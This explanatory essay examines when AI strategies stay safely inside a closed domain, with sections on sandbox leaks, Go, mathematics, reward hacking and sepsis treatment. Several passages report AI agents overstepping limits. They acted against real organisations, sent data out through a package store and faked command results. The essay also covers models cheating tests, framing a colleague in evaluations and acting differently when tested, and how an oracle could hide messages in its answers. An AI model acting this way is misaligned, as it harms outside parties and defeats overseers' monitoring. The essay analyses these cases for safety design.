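A sealed test can fail through an oversight, and some tests aren't sealed at all. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents that acted against real people and organisations after the institute deliberately gave them internet access. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs. The other 112 runs stayed within bounds only because of how the agents behaved. In a closed domain, the designer doesn't have to rely on an agent's behaviour to keep its actions inside the computer.

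### What to list when judging a seal

Someone judging a seal should write down what the system could reach if it tried, whatever it seems to want. The same five entries give very different pictures of AlphaGo and OpenAI's agents:

| What to list | AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Its next move, played by a person | Commands, files and a final answer |
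| Tools | None beyond its own search | A command line and a software installer |
| Shared resources | Computing hardware | A software store that other agents used too |
| Knowledge of its surroundings | Board positions | People, computers and the paper describing the test |
| Evidence of isolation | A person relayed every move | An outage and a security investigation had pointed to a leak |

The list of outputs should include everything that another program or person will read. The tic-tac-toe program's moves looked harmless until its opponents' software tried to process them. The designer should also ask what each tool can do beyond its intended purpose. OpenAI's agents sent messages out through the store of a software installer, a tool meant for bringing software in.

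Shared resources are easy to miss because people rarely think of them as outputs. They include memory, storage, networks, passwords and any service that two sandboxes share. Giving each agent its own copy of a service is safer than asking agents not to communicate through a common one.

A false statement from a system's designers can make a leak worse. Anthropic's prompts said that there was no internet and did not say which systems were off limits, so a model that reached a real company had a ready excuse. A clear statement of scope helps, but its effect can fade quickly. When Anthropic inserted one into replays of the Mythos 5 run, the model stopped at once in 90% of them if the reminder was the latest thing it had read, but in 40% if it had taken three more turns since. Giving the model a permitted way to give up may work better. When the instructions offered the internal research model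 a way to abandon its task without penalty, it did so in every replay that started from the point where its target had shut down.

The designer also needs to test that the isolation works. Before a run, and again after each change to the setup, someone should try to reach an outside machine from inside the sandbox by every route on the list. Anthropic says checking all the internet access paths beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal its open connection sooner.

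The system must not be able to alter this evidence. Agents faked command results in at least 96 of the OpenAI transcripts, although the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. A record of network traffic kept on a separate machine would not depend on the model's account. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* similarly concludes that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting a breach must be independent of one another.

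A lack of outside complaints is poor evidence that an AI's actions are staying inside the computer. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the break-ins, and the fourth incident, from January, went undiscovered until August.

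## Checking what leaves the domain

The fifth condition is that results do no harm when someone takes them out of the domain. Sealing off the system does not help check this condition. The results include answers such as proofs, the moves that Go players copy from a program, and the trained system itself, which developers may reuse for another task.

### From answering questions to a single bit

Yudkowsky examined the case of answers in a dialogue between two invented characters. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob assumes that it may be hostile and far more capable than people, and he looks for ways it could still do harm. He starts by pointing out that "only answer questions" is itself a goal, which the designers may fail to build in correctly. If they ask for the code of a more powerful machine, they are no safer than if they had built that machine themselves. Alice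 responds by restricting the system further and further:

| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| A sealed room on the Moon, with one radio link for answers | Currents in the circuits also send out radio waves |
| Three layers of simulation, and no information about the hardware | The system can manipulate the person who reads its answers |
| No information about people | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
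| Answers of only a few bits | It can send signals by choosing when to answer |
| Answers at a fixed time, used to choose between two policies for making AI safe | It may recommend the policy that helps a hostile AI |
| Only a verdict on whether it has proved a theorem that people chose | This might actually work, but it is useless |

The last design is the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory. People choose a theorem, the system writes a proof, and a checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Nobody reads the proof, and thermite then destroys the checker. If the checker has no faults, the system cannot get a 1 for a theorem that has no proof, so its only choice is whether to supply a proof when one exists.

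### Long answers that leave no choice

A long answer can be as safe as a short one if the system has no choice about what it contains. If the system can choose, each extra bit of output doubles the number of messages it can send, so ten bits allow 1,024 messages and 100 bits allow more than 10³⁰. Length is then a natural measure of an answer's danger.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* explains how this could work when people want to read a proof. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, so a system free to choose among them could hide a message in its choice. To prevent this, people could demand the shortest proof, or the alphabetically first of the shortest if there are several. Only one text meets this demand, so the system can supply that text or nothing.

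People can extract a proof's text with yes-or-no questions. Once they know its length, they ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0. If so, they ask whether one begins with 00, and otherwise whether one begins with 10. A proof of 1,000 bits takes about 1,000 questions.

The system can back up a "yes" with an example, but a "no" means that no such example exists, which is harder to confirm. The checker can test a "no" with an interactive proof, in which it sends the system a series of random challenges. A system that makes a false claim will almost certainly fail one of them. In theory, this works for any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take extremely long. Nobody knows whether a real system could do the extra work this requires for a proof of any size.

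Even then, the system can vary how long it takes, though people can prevent this by always waiting until a fixed deadline. It can also stay silent about a theorem it can prove, and the checker can't distinguish this from a real failure. With a list of 20 theorems it can prove, the system can produce about a million different patterns of success and failure. If people choose each question based on the last answer, the system could lead them towards a plan that suits it. The article calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. Fixing all the questions in advance would help, but people would then have to know from the start everything they will want to ask.

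### The Riemann hypothesis as a test of the dialogue

When Bob calls the oracle useless, Alice replies that it could tell them whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. He grants that the oracle would put some areas of mathematics decades ahead, but thinks it would advance his own field, the theory of safe AI, by a month at most. Researchers in that field spend most of their time working out which theorem they need, and rarely have one ready for a machine to prove.

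In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released all 17 million lines of the proof of the hypothesis rather than just a yes-or-no answer. A 76,000-line version followed five days later.

A rough calculation shows how far this was from Alice's design. Suppose the writer of a formal proof has one free choice between two options in every 100 lines, such as which of two steps to put first. Over 17 million lines, those choices could encode 170,000 bits, or about 21,000 characters of hidden text. The short version would have room for only 95 characters. People are also more likely to read the short version, so its visible content has more influence. Even if this particular proof hides nothing, the checkers confirmed only that it was valid and did not test for hidden text.

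Bob's charge of uselessness is too strong for mathematics. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a single trustworthy bit confirming it would have removed that assumption from all of them. Mathematicians would not have learned the ideas in the proof, which may help with other problems. But Bob wanted something that would protect the world from dangerous AI, and the full proof has not done that either.

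Alice's last suggestion is to let the system propose theorems as well as prove them. It might outline a design for a safe AI and prove something about it. Bob fears that the design would contain a trap. He seems right about this, because a checker confirms that a theorem is true but not that it covers everything people care about. A system could offer a program with a valid proof that it never crashes, and the program could still send its users' files to a stranger.

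The danger is much smaller in pure mathematics, where the main harm a system can do by picking its own theorems is to waste people's time or direct their attention. The Riemann hypothesis does not carry even this risk, because a person stated it in 1859. A designer can therefore let a system choose theorems about numbers more freely than theorems about software, machines or other AI systems that someone intends to use.

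### Answers that do harm because they are true

The provability oracle protects people from a hostile system, but it doesn't stop them from using it against one another. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* lists breaking ciphers and finding software vulnerabilities among the things a powerful oracle could clearly do. Suppose an attacker has the original and encrypted forms of a message, and the cipher uses a 128-bit key. A computer can quickly test any proposed key, so "Is there a key that fits and begins with 1?" is a precise mathematical question. After 128 such questions, the attacker has the whole key and can read everything else encrypted with it.

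The system cannot mislead anyone here, and every answer is a single correct bit. Even one answer could still do damage, because people who learn that a fast attack on a widely used cipher exists will know it is worth searching for.

A proof checker can't prevent this kind of harm, because the mathematics is correct. Before the system starts work on a question, someone has to ask who could use the answer and whom it would expose. If the answer might break a cipher that banks rely on, the team should arrange in advance to keep the result private until the banks have replaced the cipher.

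### How professional Go players changed

A strategy can leave a domain without anyone deciding to release it, because people who watch a strong program copy its moves. Go provides an unusually good record of this. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They focused on the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI.

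KataGo evaluated each move, simulating 10,000 continuations per decision. A move's score was 100 minus the chance of winning that the player gave up, in percentage points. If KataGo's preferred move gave a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gave 47%, the move scored 95. Scores improved little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared in 2017.

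Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen before in their records. Before superhuman AI, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, so new moves were on average only 0.09 points worse.

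Three findings suggest that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, so Shin and colleagues repeated the analysis on the other 60% and found a similar improvement. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. And players got better at responding when an opponent departed from KataGo's recommendations, where they could not have memorised a reply.

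These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they all use KataGo to judge the moves. Professionals who train with such programs may pick up the programs' habits of play, including mistakes, and KataGo would score those mistakes as good moves.

A match in July 2026 provides evidence that does not depend on KataGo's evaluations. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo had previously dominated professionals given the same advantage. Three games are too few to measure progress, but Lee Sedol's assessment supports the same conclusion. In 장 (2026), *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, he says the difference between Shin's strength and his own is like that between heaven and earth.

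### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players had to work out the programs' ideas for themselves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such ideas directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its network's internal activity that accompanied particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained something missing from human games and another AI program could learn from examples of it.

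Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, then took part in a three-stage experiment. They first solved puzzles based on three or four of these ideas. Next, they saw the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

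| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but one solved only one more puzzle than before. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may have come from practice or easier puzzles. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed the same idea on a related puzzle afterwards. The idea was to give up material to gain space, and Schut and colleagues suspect that it conflicts with the order of priorities people learn. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments and then chose another.

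One of the ideas they studied included a line in which White gives up the queen for two lesser pieces to gain a lasting advantage. Chess teachers warn against such exchanges, but a grandmaster can play through the line before trying it. Copying a strategy in chess is as safe as an AI playing it, because a player whose strategy fails loses only a game.

### What players and mathematicians lost

Better play had downsides that no Go score measures. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Lee Sedol said after move 37 that AlphaGo was surely creative. Lee retired in 2019. In an interview (연, 2026, *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*), he explains that he learned Go as an art, which should have no correct answers, and that players now study from something like an answer sheet. He had hoped to find new directions for the game and inspire others, and his profession lost its meaning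 for him when he had to follow AI instead. He calls himself the first person to lose a job to AI, although he would still accept the match.

Lee's view of AI is mixed. In *8 years later* (2024), on Google's blog, he says that students can learn far more from games played by AI, and that he is optimistic as long as people set clear principles for the technology. But 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해”* (2026) reports that he thinks AI has widened the gap between players, because the best ones make better use of it.

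Early-career mathematicians now face a similar change. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected academic posts to be harder to get. More than three quarters said AI had reduced their motivation to do research, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

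One respondent's lab had agreed to work on a problem with little help from AI. A visiting student heard about the problem and sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof. Another respondent feared that a university would rather give a professor $2,000 of computing than pay a postdoctoral researcher $40,000 a year.

Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. They distributed it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Almost all the answers came before OpenAI released its 722 papers in October and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The survey measured what people expected to do, not how many have left.

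Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that mathematicians should stop competing with machines to produce theorems and concentrate on understanding and explaining mathematics. They want universities to judge candidates more by talks, discussion and mentoring than by papers alone. These changes might preserve the profession, but they would not restore the chance Lee missed to find the new ideas himself.

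A ban on unusual moves might not have prevented these losses. A program limited to familiar moves could still have beaten Lee if it chose among them well enough, and a prover that used only standard methods could still have solved a student's thesis problem first. Much of the harm comes from the system's strength. But Lee's complaint about the answer sheet is partly about novelty, since a program that played only human moves would have left more for people to discover. Someone deciding whether to release a strong system should consider these losses, even if every move it makes is harmless in the game.

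### When the trained system leaves

AlphaGo's networks could only evaluate Go positions, so DeepMind could copy them anywhere without much risk. But a language model that trains on programming problems may later answer medical questions or manage someone's email, and it carries whatever it learned in training into those tasks.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also misbehaved in unrelated tests, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Outsiders could not repeat the study exactly because they did not have Anthropic's models or training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt it at AISI with four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

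The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning on programming problems with tests that a model could cheat on in three ways, such as ending the program early with a code that signals success. In one version, they described the tricks in the instructions and asked the model not to use them. In another, the model first read about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that described the tricks. A third version accidentally combined the two.

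All four models learned to cheat in most runs when the instructions described the tricks. When they had only read the articles, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models didn't. Golechha and colleagues then gave the models six tests of misbehaviour outside the training tasks. The highest rates came from a test of whether a model would frame a colleague:

| Model | How it learned about the tricks | Average over six tests | Framed a colleague |
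|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Articles | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Articles | 5.7% | 15% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Articles | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Articles | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Both | 14.8% | 71% |

The misbehaviour was uneven, which the averages don't show. In the first Olmo 7B run, the framing test accounted for almost 11 of the 12.8 points. The researchers also trained comparison models on the same problems with the tricks disabled. After reading the articles, Olmo 32B clearly misbehaved more than its comparison model, but the result for Olmo 7B was less certain because its comparison model also got somewhat worse. GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat in the combined version but then misbehaved less than before.

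Two of the models misbehaved more after reading the articles, before they had cheated at all. Anthropic had not found this. Some of the effect may therefore come from reading about cheating, and learning to cheat does not reliably make a model misbehave elsewhere.

Anthropic had also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that cheating is acceptable. The idea is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to see itself as breaking rules. When Golechha and colleagues tried six instructions on Olmo 7B, the model learned to cheat under all of them. On two tests, misbehaviour was most frequent with inoculation prompts, and the researchers describe their results as less clear than Anthropic's. They tested one small model with one training setting, so this is weak evidence against the remedy, but it is still a reason for designers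 not to rely on the remedy alone.

Testing the model before release is another incomplete safeguard. Anthropic says its checks gave no warning of the severe misbehaviour its models later showed in the cybersecurity incidents. It has since added a test with a faulty setup and no permitted solution, which resembles the situation where those models went wrong. Anthropic did not find a single root cause, so the incidents can't be attributed to cheating in training. Golechha and colleagues also found that one of their worst models behaved better when the instructions suggested it was being tested. The effect was small and they are not confident in it, but it means a model could behave worse in use than in testing.

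In all these experiments, the success test accepted work that people did not want, so the second condition had already failed inside the domain. It is safest to repair the test before the model learns to cheat. If the model has already learned to, the designer should also go back to a copy from before the cheating began, because repairing the test does not undo what the model has learned. A team that wants only a proof or a winning strategy can keep that result and delete the model that found it.

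## Medicine: when a new strategy is tried on a patient

A hospital can't take back a dose after the patient has received it, the way a team can delete a bad model or forget a lost game of Go. Sepsis is a good test case because it is deadly and doctors still disagree about how to treat it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* defines it as life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's faulty response to an infection. Septic shock, its most severe form, kills more than 40% of the hospital patients who develop it.

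Doctors have traditionally given these patients fluid through a drip until it stops helping, then added vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They usually aim for an average pressure above 65 millimetres of mercury, but a single target doesn't seem to suit everyone. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluid and vasopressors.

Treatment meets almost none of the six conditions, although it resembles Go in being a series of choices that leads to a final result. The doctor chooses a dose, the patient's health changes, and eventually the patient lives or dies.

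In medicine, nobody knows the rules completely. Treatment decisions strongly affect how patients do on average, but *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) calls their influence on individual outcomes "largely unknowable". The test of success is also incomplete. Survival for 90 days is easy to count, but it gives the same score to a patient who goes home well, one who needs dialysis for life, and one who dies on day 91.

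Medicine comes closest to meeting the third condition, that the rules are enforced without fault. A body can't break the laws of biology, so a treatment can't succeed by exploiting a bug, as the Q\*bert player did. But a system that learns from hospital records can learn from errors in them. One large American database contained more than 10,000 different labels for prescriptions of a single vasopressor, norepinephrine.

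Medicine clearly doesn't meet the other three conditions. Antibiotics for one patient can breed resistant bacteria that infect others. A recommended dose is useful only if someone gives it, so the AI's output has to be acted on outside the computer. And a failed attempt may kill the patient, so treatment can't be restarted like a game of Go.

### The AI Clinician

In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski of Imperial College London and his colleagues published the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system for sepsis, in *Nature Medicine*. It learned from the records of about 17,000 intensive care stays at one Boston hospital, not by treating patients, and the team tested it on records of about 79,000 stays at other American hospitals.

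The team divided each stay into four-hour periods and described the patient in each period with 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and age. A computer sorted these descriptions into 750 groups of similar descriptions, which served as the states. The actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid dose ranges and five vasopressor dose ranges.

The team counted what happened in the records to estimate how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another. These estimates took the place of a game's rules. The reward was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not, and the system calculated which action in each state led to the highest expected reward. On average, it recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors had given. In the test records, the fewest deaths occurred among patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations.

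*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* cites an estimate that such a system could cut deaths from about 13% of patients to about 5%, but no doctor had used the system to treat anyone. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) describe it as a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly to patients.

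They also made the planning conservative by letting the system choose only actions that doctors had taken reasonably often in the same state. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. The restriction rules out anything as odd as a dose nobody has ever given, but the whole course of treatment can still be unfamiliar.

### One patient in 9.8 million

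To judge a new policy from old records, researchers look for patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. Importance sampling, the method behind the AI Clinician's evaluation, gives each patient a weight:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) ÷ b(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) ÷ b(a₂ | s₂)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) ÷ b(a_T | s_T)]

T is the number of decisions, and s and a are the patient's state and the doctor's action at each one. The new policy would have chosen that action with probability π, and the doctors chose it with probability b. A patient whose treatment was common under the new policy but rare among doctors gets a large weight, to stand in for the many who would have received it. Researchers estimate the policy's survival rate by adding up the weights of the patients who survived and dividing by the total number of patients. The AI Clinician's team divided by the sum of all patients'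 weights instead.

Suppose the new policy always recommends one particular dose, which doctors chose one time in five. Each dose that matches the recommendation multiplies the patient's weight by 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and a single mismatch makes the weight zero. With two decisions per patient, about 40 patients in 1,000 match both times. Each has a weight of 25, so together they represent all 1,000. If 30 of the 40 survived, the estimated survival rate is 75%. This estimate is imprecise but has some value.

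With ten decisions, the share of patients who match every time is

(1/5)¹⁰ = 1/9,765,625,

or about one patient in 9.8 million. The AI Clinician's two sets of records covered fewer than 100,000 stays, so at this rate they would probably not contain even one such patient. If they did contain exactly one, the team's version of the estimate would be a survival rate of either 0% or 100%. Finding a hundred such patients would take almost a billion records. Ten decisions is not an unusually large number either, since the stays Komorowski and colleagues studied lasted about 14 periods on average.

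This also shows why the limit on rare actions gives less protection than it seems to. If doctors choose each of the ten recommended doses 5% of the time, every dose has a precedent, but only about one patient in 10 trillion would receive all ten, so the whole treatment may never have been tried.

Researchers can avoid weights of zero by letting the new policy occasionally choose other doses. A patient with several mismatches would still get almost no weight, so a few patients would continue to dominate the estimate. For a dose that no doctor has ever given, b is zero and the ratio is undefined, and the records contain no information about what the dose does.

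Doctors' treatment matches a policy more often for some patients than for others. Doctors often agree to give nothing to a patient who is recovering, but differ more about one who is getting worse. Patients whose treatment matches the policy throughout may therefore be healthier than average, which can make the policy look good.

### The case for giving no drugs

In a 2019 critique of the AI Clinician, Russell Jeter and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to judge a policy of never giving anyone fluid or vasopressors. In most of their runs, this policy scored better than the doctors' own decisions, although withholding both from every patient in septic shock would be dangerous.

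Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method judges the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drug, who are the healthiest. They argued that this bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. If the bias were strong, they wrote, the system would mostly recommend no treatment. They also pointed out that the doctors' decisions were closer to the no-drug policy than the AI Clinician's were, yet scored lowest of the three.

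This reply shows that the AI Clinician isn't simply the no-drug policy, but it doesn't make the method reliable, because the method still ranked a dangerous policy above ordinary care. The estimate could also be biased without the AI Clinician favoring no drugs, because researchers used the estimate to judge whole policies, not to choose each dose.

Jeter's team also asked how well the table of transitions fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues answered by using it to simulate 2.5 million patients, of whom 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% of the real patients. But the simulation treated patients as doctors had treated the real ones. Matching the death rate under the doctors' policy is weak evidence about a new policy, just as a record of human games didn't show what would happen after move 37.

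Some of the criticism was weaker. The critics studied only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors, and they built their own model instead of running the original. Their work therefore can't show whether the AI Clinician's results would replicate. Leaving out patients who received only one treatment or neither also removes one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all.

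The two sides also disagreed about how to measure success. Jeter's team wanted more attention to low blood pressure, a danger that doctors can correct within minutes. Komorowski's team chose survival because earlier trials had found that treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels could leave patients worse off in the long run. Experienced doctors, they wrote, often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". Survival seems the better choice, since it is closer to what patients want. But it gives a single result months after a dozen or more decisions, and doesn't show which of them helped.

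Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, combined factors linked to death and the measurements that treatment guidelines use in one reward. They also drew on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from people's behaviour. This reward gives the system more frequent feedback, but it also builds in current medical opinion about which measurements matter.

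### What the doctor saw and the database didn't

More records would solve the shortage of matching patients, but they would still leave out things that doctors respond to and nobody writes down, such as a patient's grey skin. If those things also affect survival, a comparison of treatments can make the better one look worse.

Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records, but doctors can see that 50 of them are sicker. A drug raises everyone's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60% for the sicker patients and from 90% to 100% for the others. The doctors give it to 40 of the sicker patients and 10 of the others.

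| | Received the drug | Survived | Did not receive it | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly worse | 40 | 24 | 10 | 5 |
| Others | 10 | 10 | 40 | 36 |
| Total | 50 | 34 (68%) | 50 | 41 (82%) |

The drug helps everyone, but in the totals it appears to lower survival by 14 points. A system trained only on the records would learn to avoid it. Adding a million more patients would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Importance sampling doesn't correct this, because the probability b has to account for everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome.

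Omer Gottesman and colleagues, including members of the AI Clinician's team, discuss this problem in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019). They advise readers of such studies to ask whether the system had access to everything that influenced the doctors, how many patients actually inform the estimate, and whether the policy would work as intended on future patients. The first two questions correspond to the hidden signs and the missing matches. The third matters because hospitals change their equipment and habits, so the estimated rules may be out of date by the time someone uses them.

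### When to start vasopressin

A narrower question is easier to answer from patient records. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Guidelines already list vasopressin as an option, so only the timing is new. The study, known as OVISS, covered 14,453 patients from 232 American hospitals. According to ESICM's *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), the system learned from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, and the researchers tested it on 628 more from California and 10,217 from elsewhere.

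Lesnick, who summarised the study for emergency doctors, lists how its advice differed from what doctors did:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median start after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start, in micrograms per kilogram per minute | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had 0.81 times the odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for other differences (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, the odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67. Multiplying by 0.81 gives 0.54, which corresponds to a death rate of 35%. If the rule caused the difference, it would save about five of every hundred such patients.

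The OVISS study can't establish that starting vasopressin earlier reduced in-hospital deaths. Adjustment accounts only for recorded differences, and doctors who start vasopressin early may also do other things differently. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS doesn't show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

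Other studies of records are inconclusive. ICU Management & Practice (2025) describes one in which patients who started vasopressin within six hours had 0.69 times the odds of dying, and each hour of delay added 2% to the risk. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* concludes from another that the severity of the shock matters more than any fixed deadline. Randomised trials should be more reliable, and according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, earlier ones did not show that vasopressin significantly reduced deaths. Those trials are a reason to doubt a large benefit, but they tested the drug, not this rule for when each patient should get it.

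A direct test would randomly assign patients to the rule or to usual care. The trial would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 40% to 35% by the usual statistical standard. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers planned to introduce the model in real clinical settings before expanding it nationally.

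Such a trial would also measure whether doctors follow the advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical care doctors chose treatments with AI advice, and experts rated every option on a grid of possible treatments. The study compared the doctors' choices with those they would have made by always agreeing with the AI. It also distinguished plans that the advice mentioned from neighbouring plans and from all others, since advice can move a doctor towards a treatment it never mentions. If doctors ignored enough advice to halve the benefit in the OVISS example, a trial would need about four times as many patients to detect it.

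### Diagnosis without a patient

Diagnosis is easier to make into a closed domain than treatment, because a past case already has an answer. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases step by step. Microsoft AI announced the result in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The system first sees a few sentences about a real patient whose case appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only if the system asks for it. Another model grades the final answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

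MAI-DxO uses one language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to wasteful tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel asked about this before ordering tests and reached the right diagnosis at a cost of $795. Without the panel, the same language model suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

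EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores from October:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the journal | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. The doctors were generalists working alone, while a hospital would send many of the complex cases to specialists.

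MAI-DxO could safely use any line of questioning in this test, because a needless biopsy hurt nobody and the system could try again with the next case. But people often ordered tests that the original patient never had, so the Gatekeeper made up results that fitted the rest of the case. When doctors reviewed 508 of its replies, they flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had given away the diagnosis. The review is good evidence that the simulation didn't leak answers, but not that a real patient's test would have given the invented result.

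The score also leaves out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. All the patients in the journal's cases are ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. If one person in 1,000 has a certain disease, a system that detects every case but also wrongly diagnoses 5% of healthy people would give about 50 false diagnoses for every correct one.

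Tests cost money in the simulation, with prices from an American health system. The researchers use price as a rough stand-in for the other reasons to limit testing, such as pain, delay and the risk of injury. A cheap test can be risky and an expensive one harmless, so a system that spends little may still expose the patient to these harms. The score also doesn't measure treatment.

Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system and doctors will evaluate the same patients independently. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the study will test how well the system identifies the most urgent patients in an emergency waiting room. Healthy and mildly ill people also come to emergency departments, so the study could measure false alarms, which the simulated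 cases could not.

### Molecules that people can test first

An AI system can also use an unusual strategy to design a drug, before any patient is involved. It then doesn't matter how strange the design is or how the system arrived at it, because people can make the molecule and test it.

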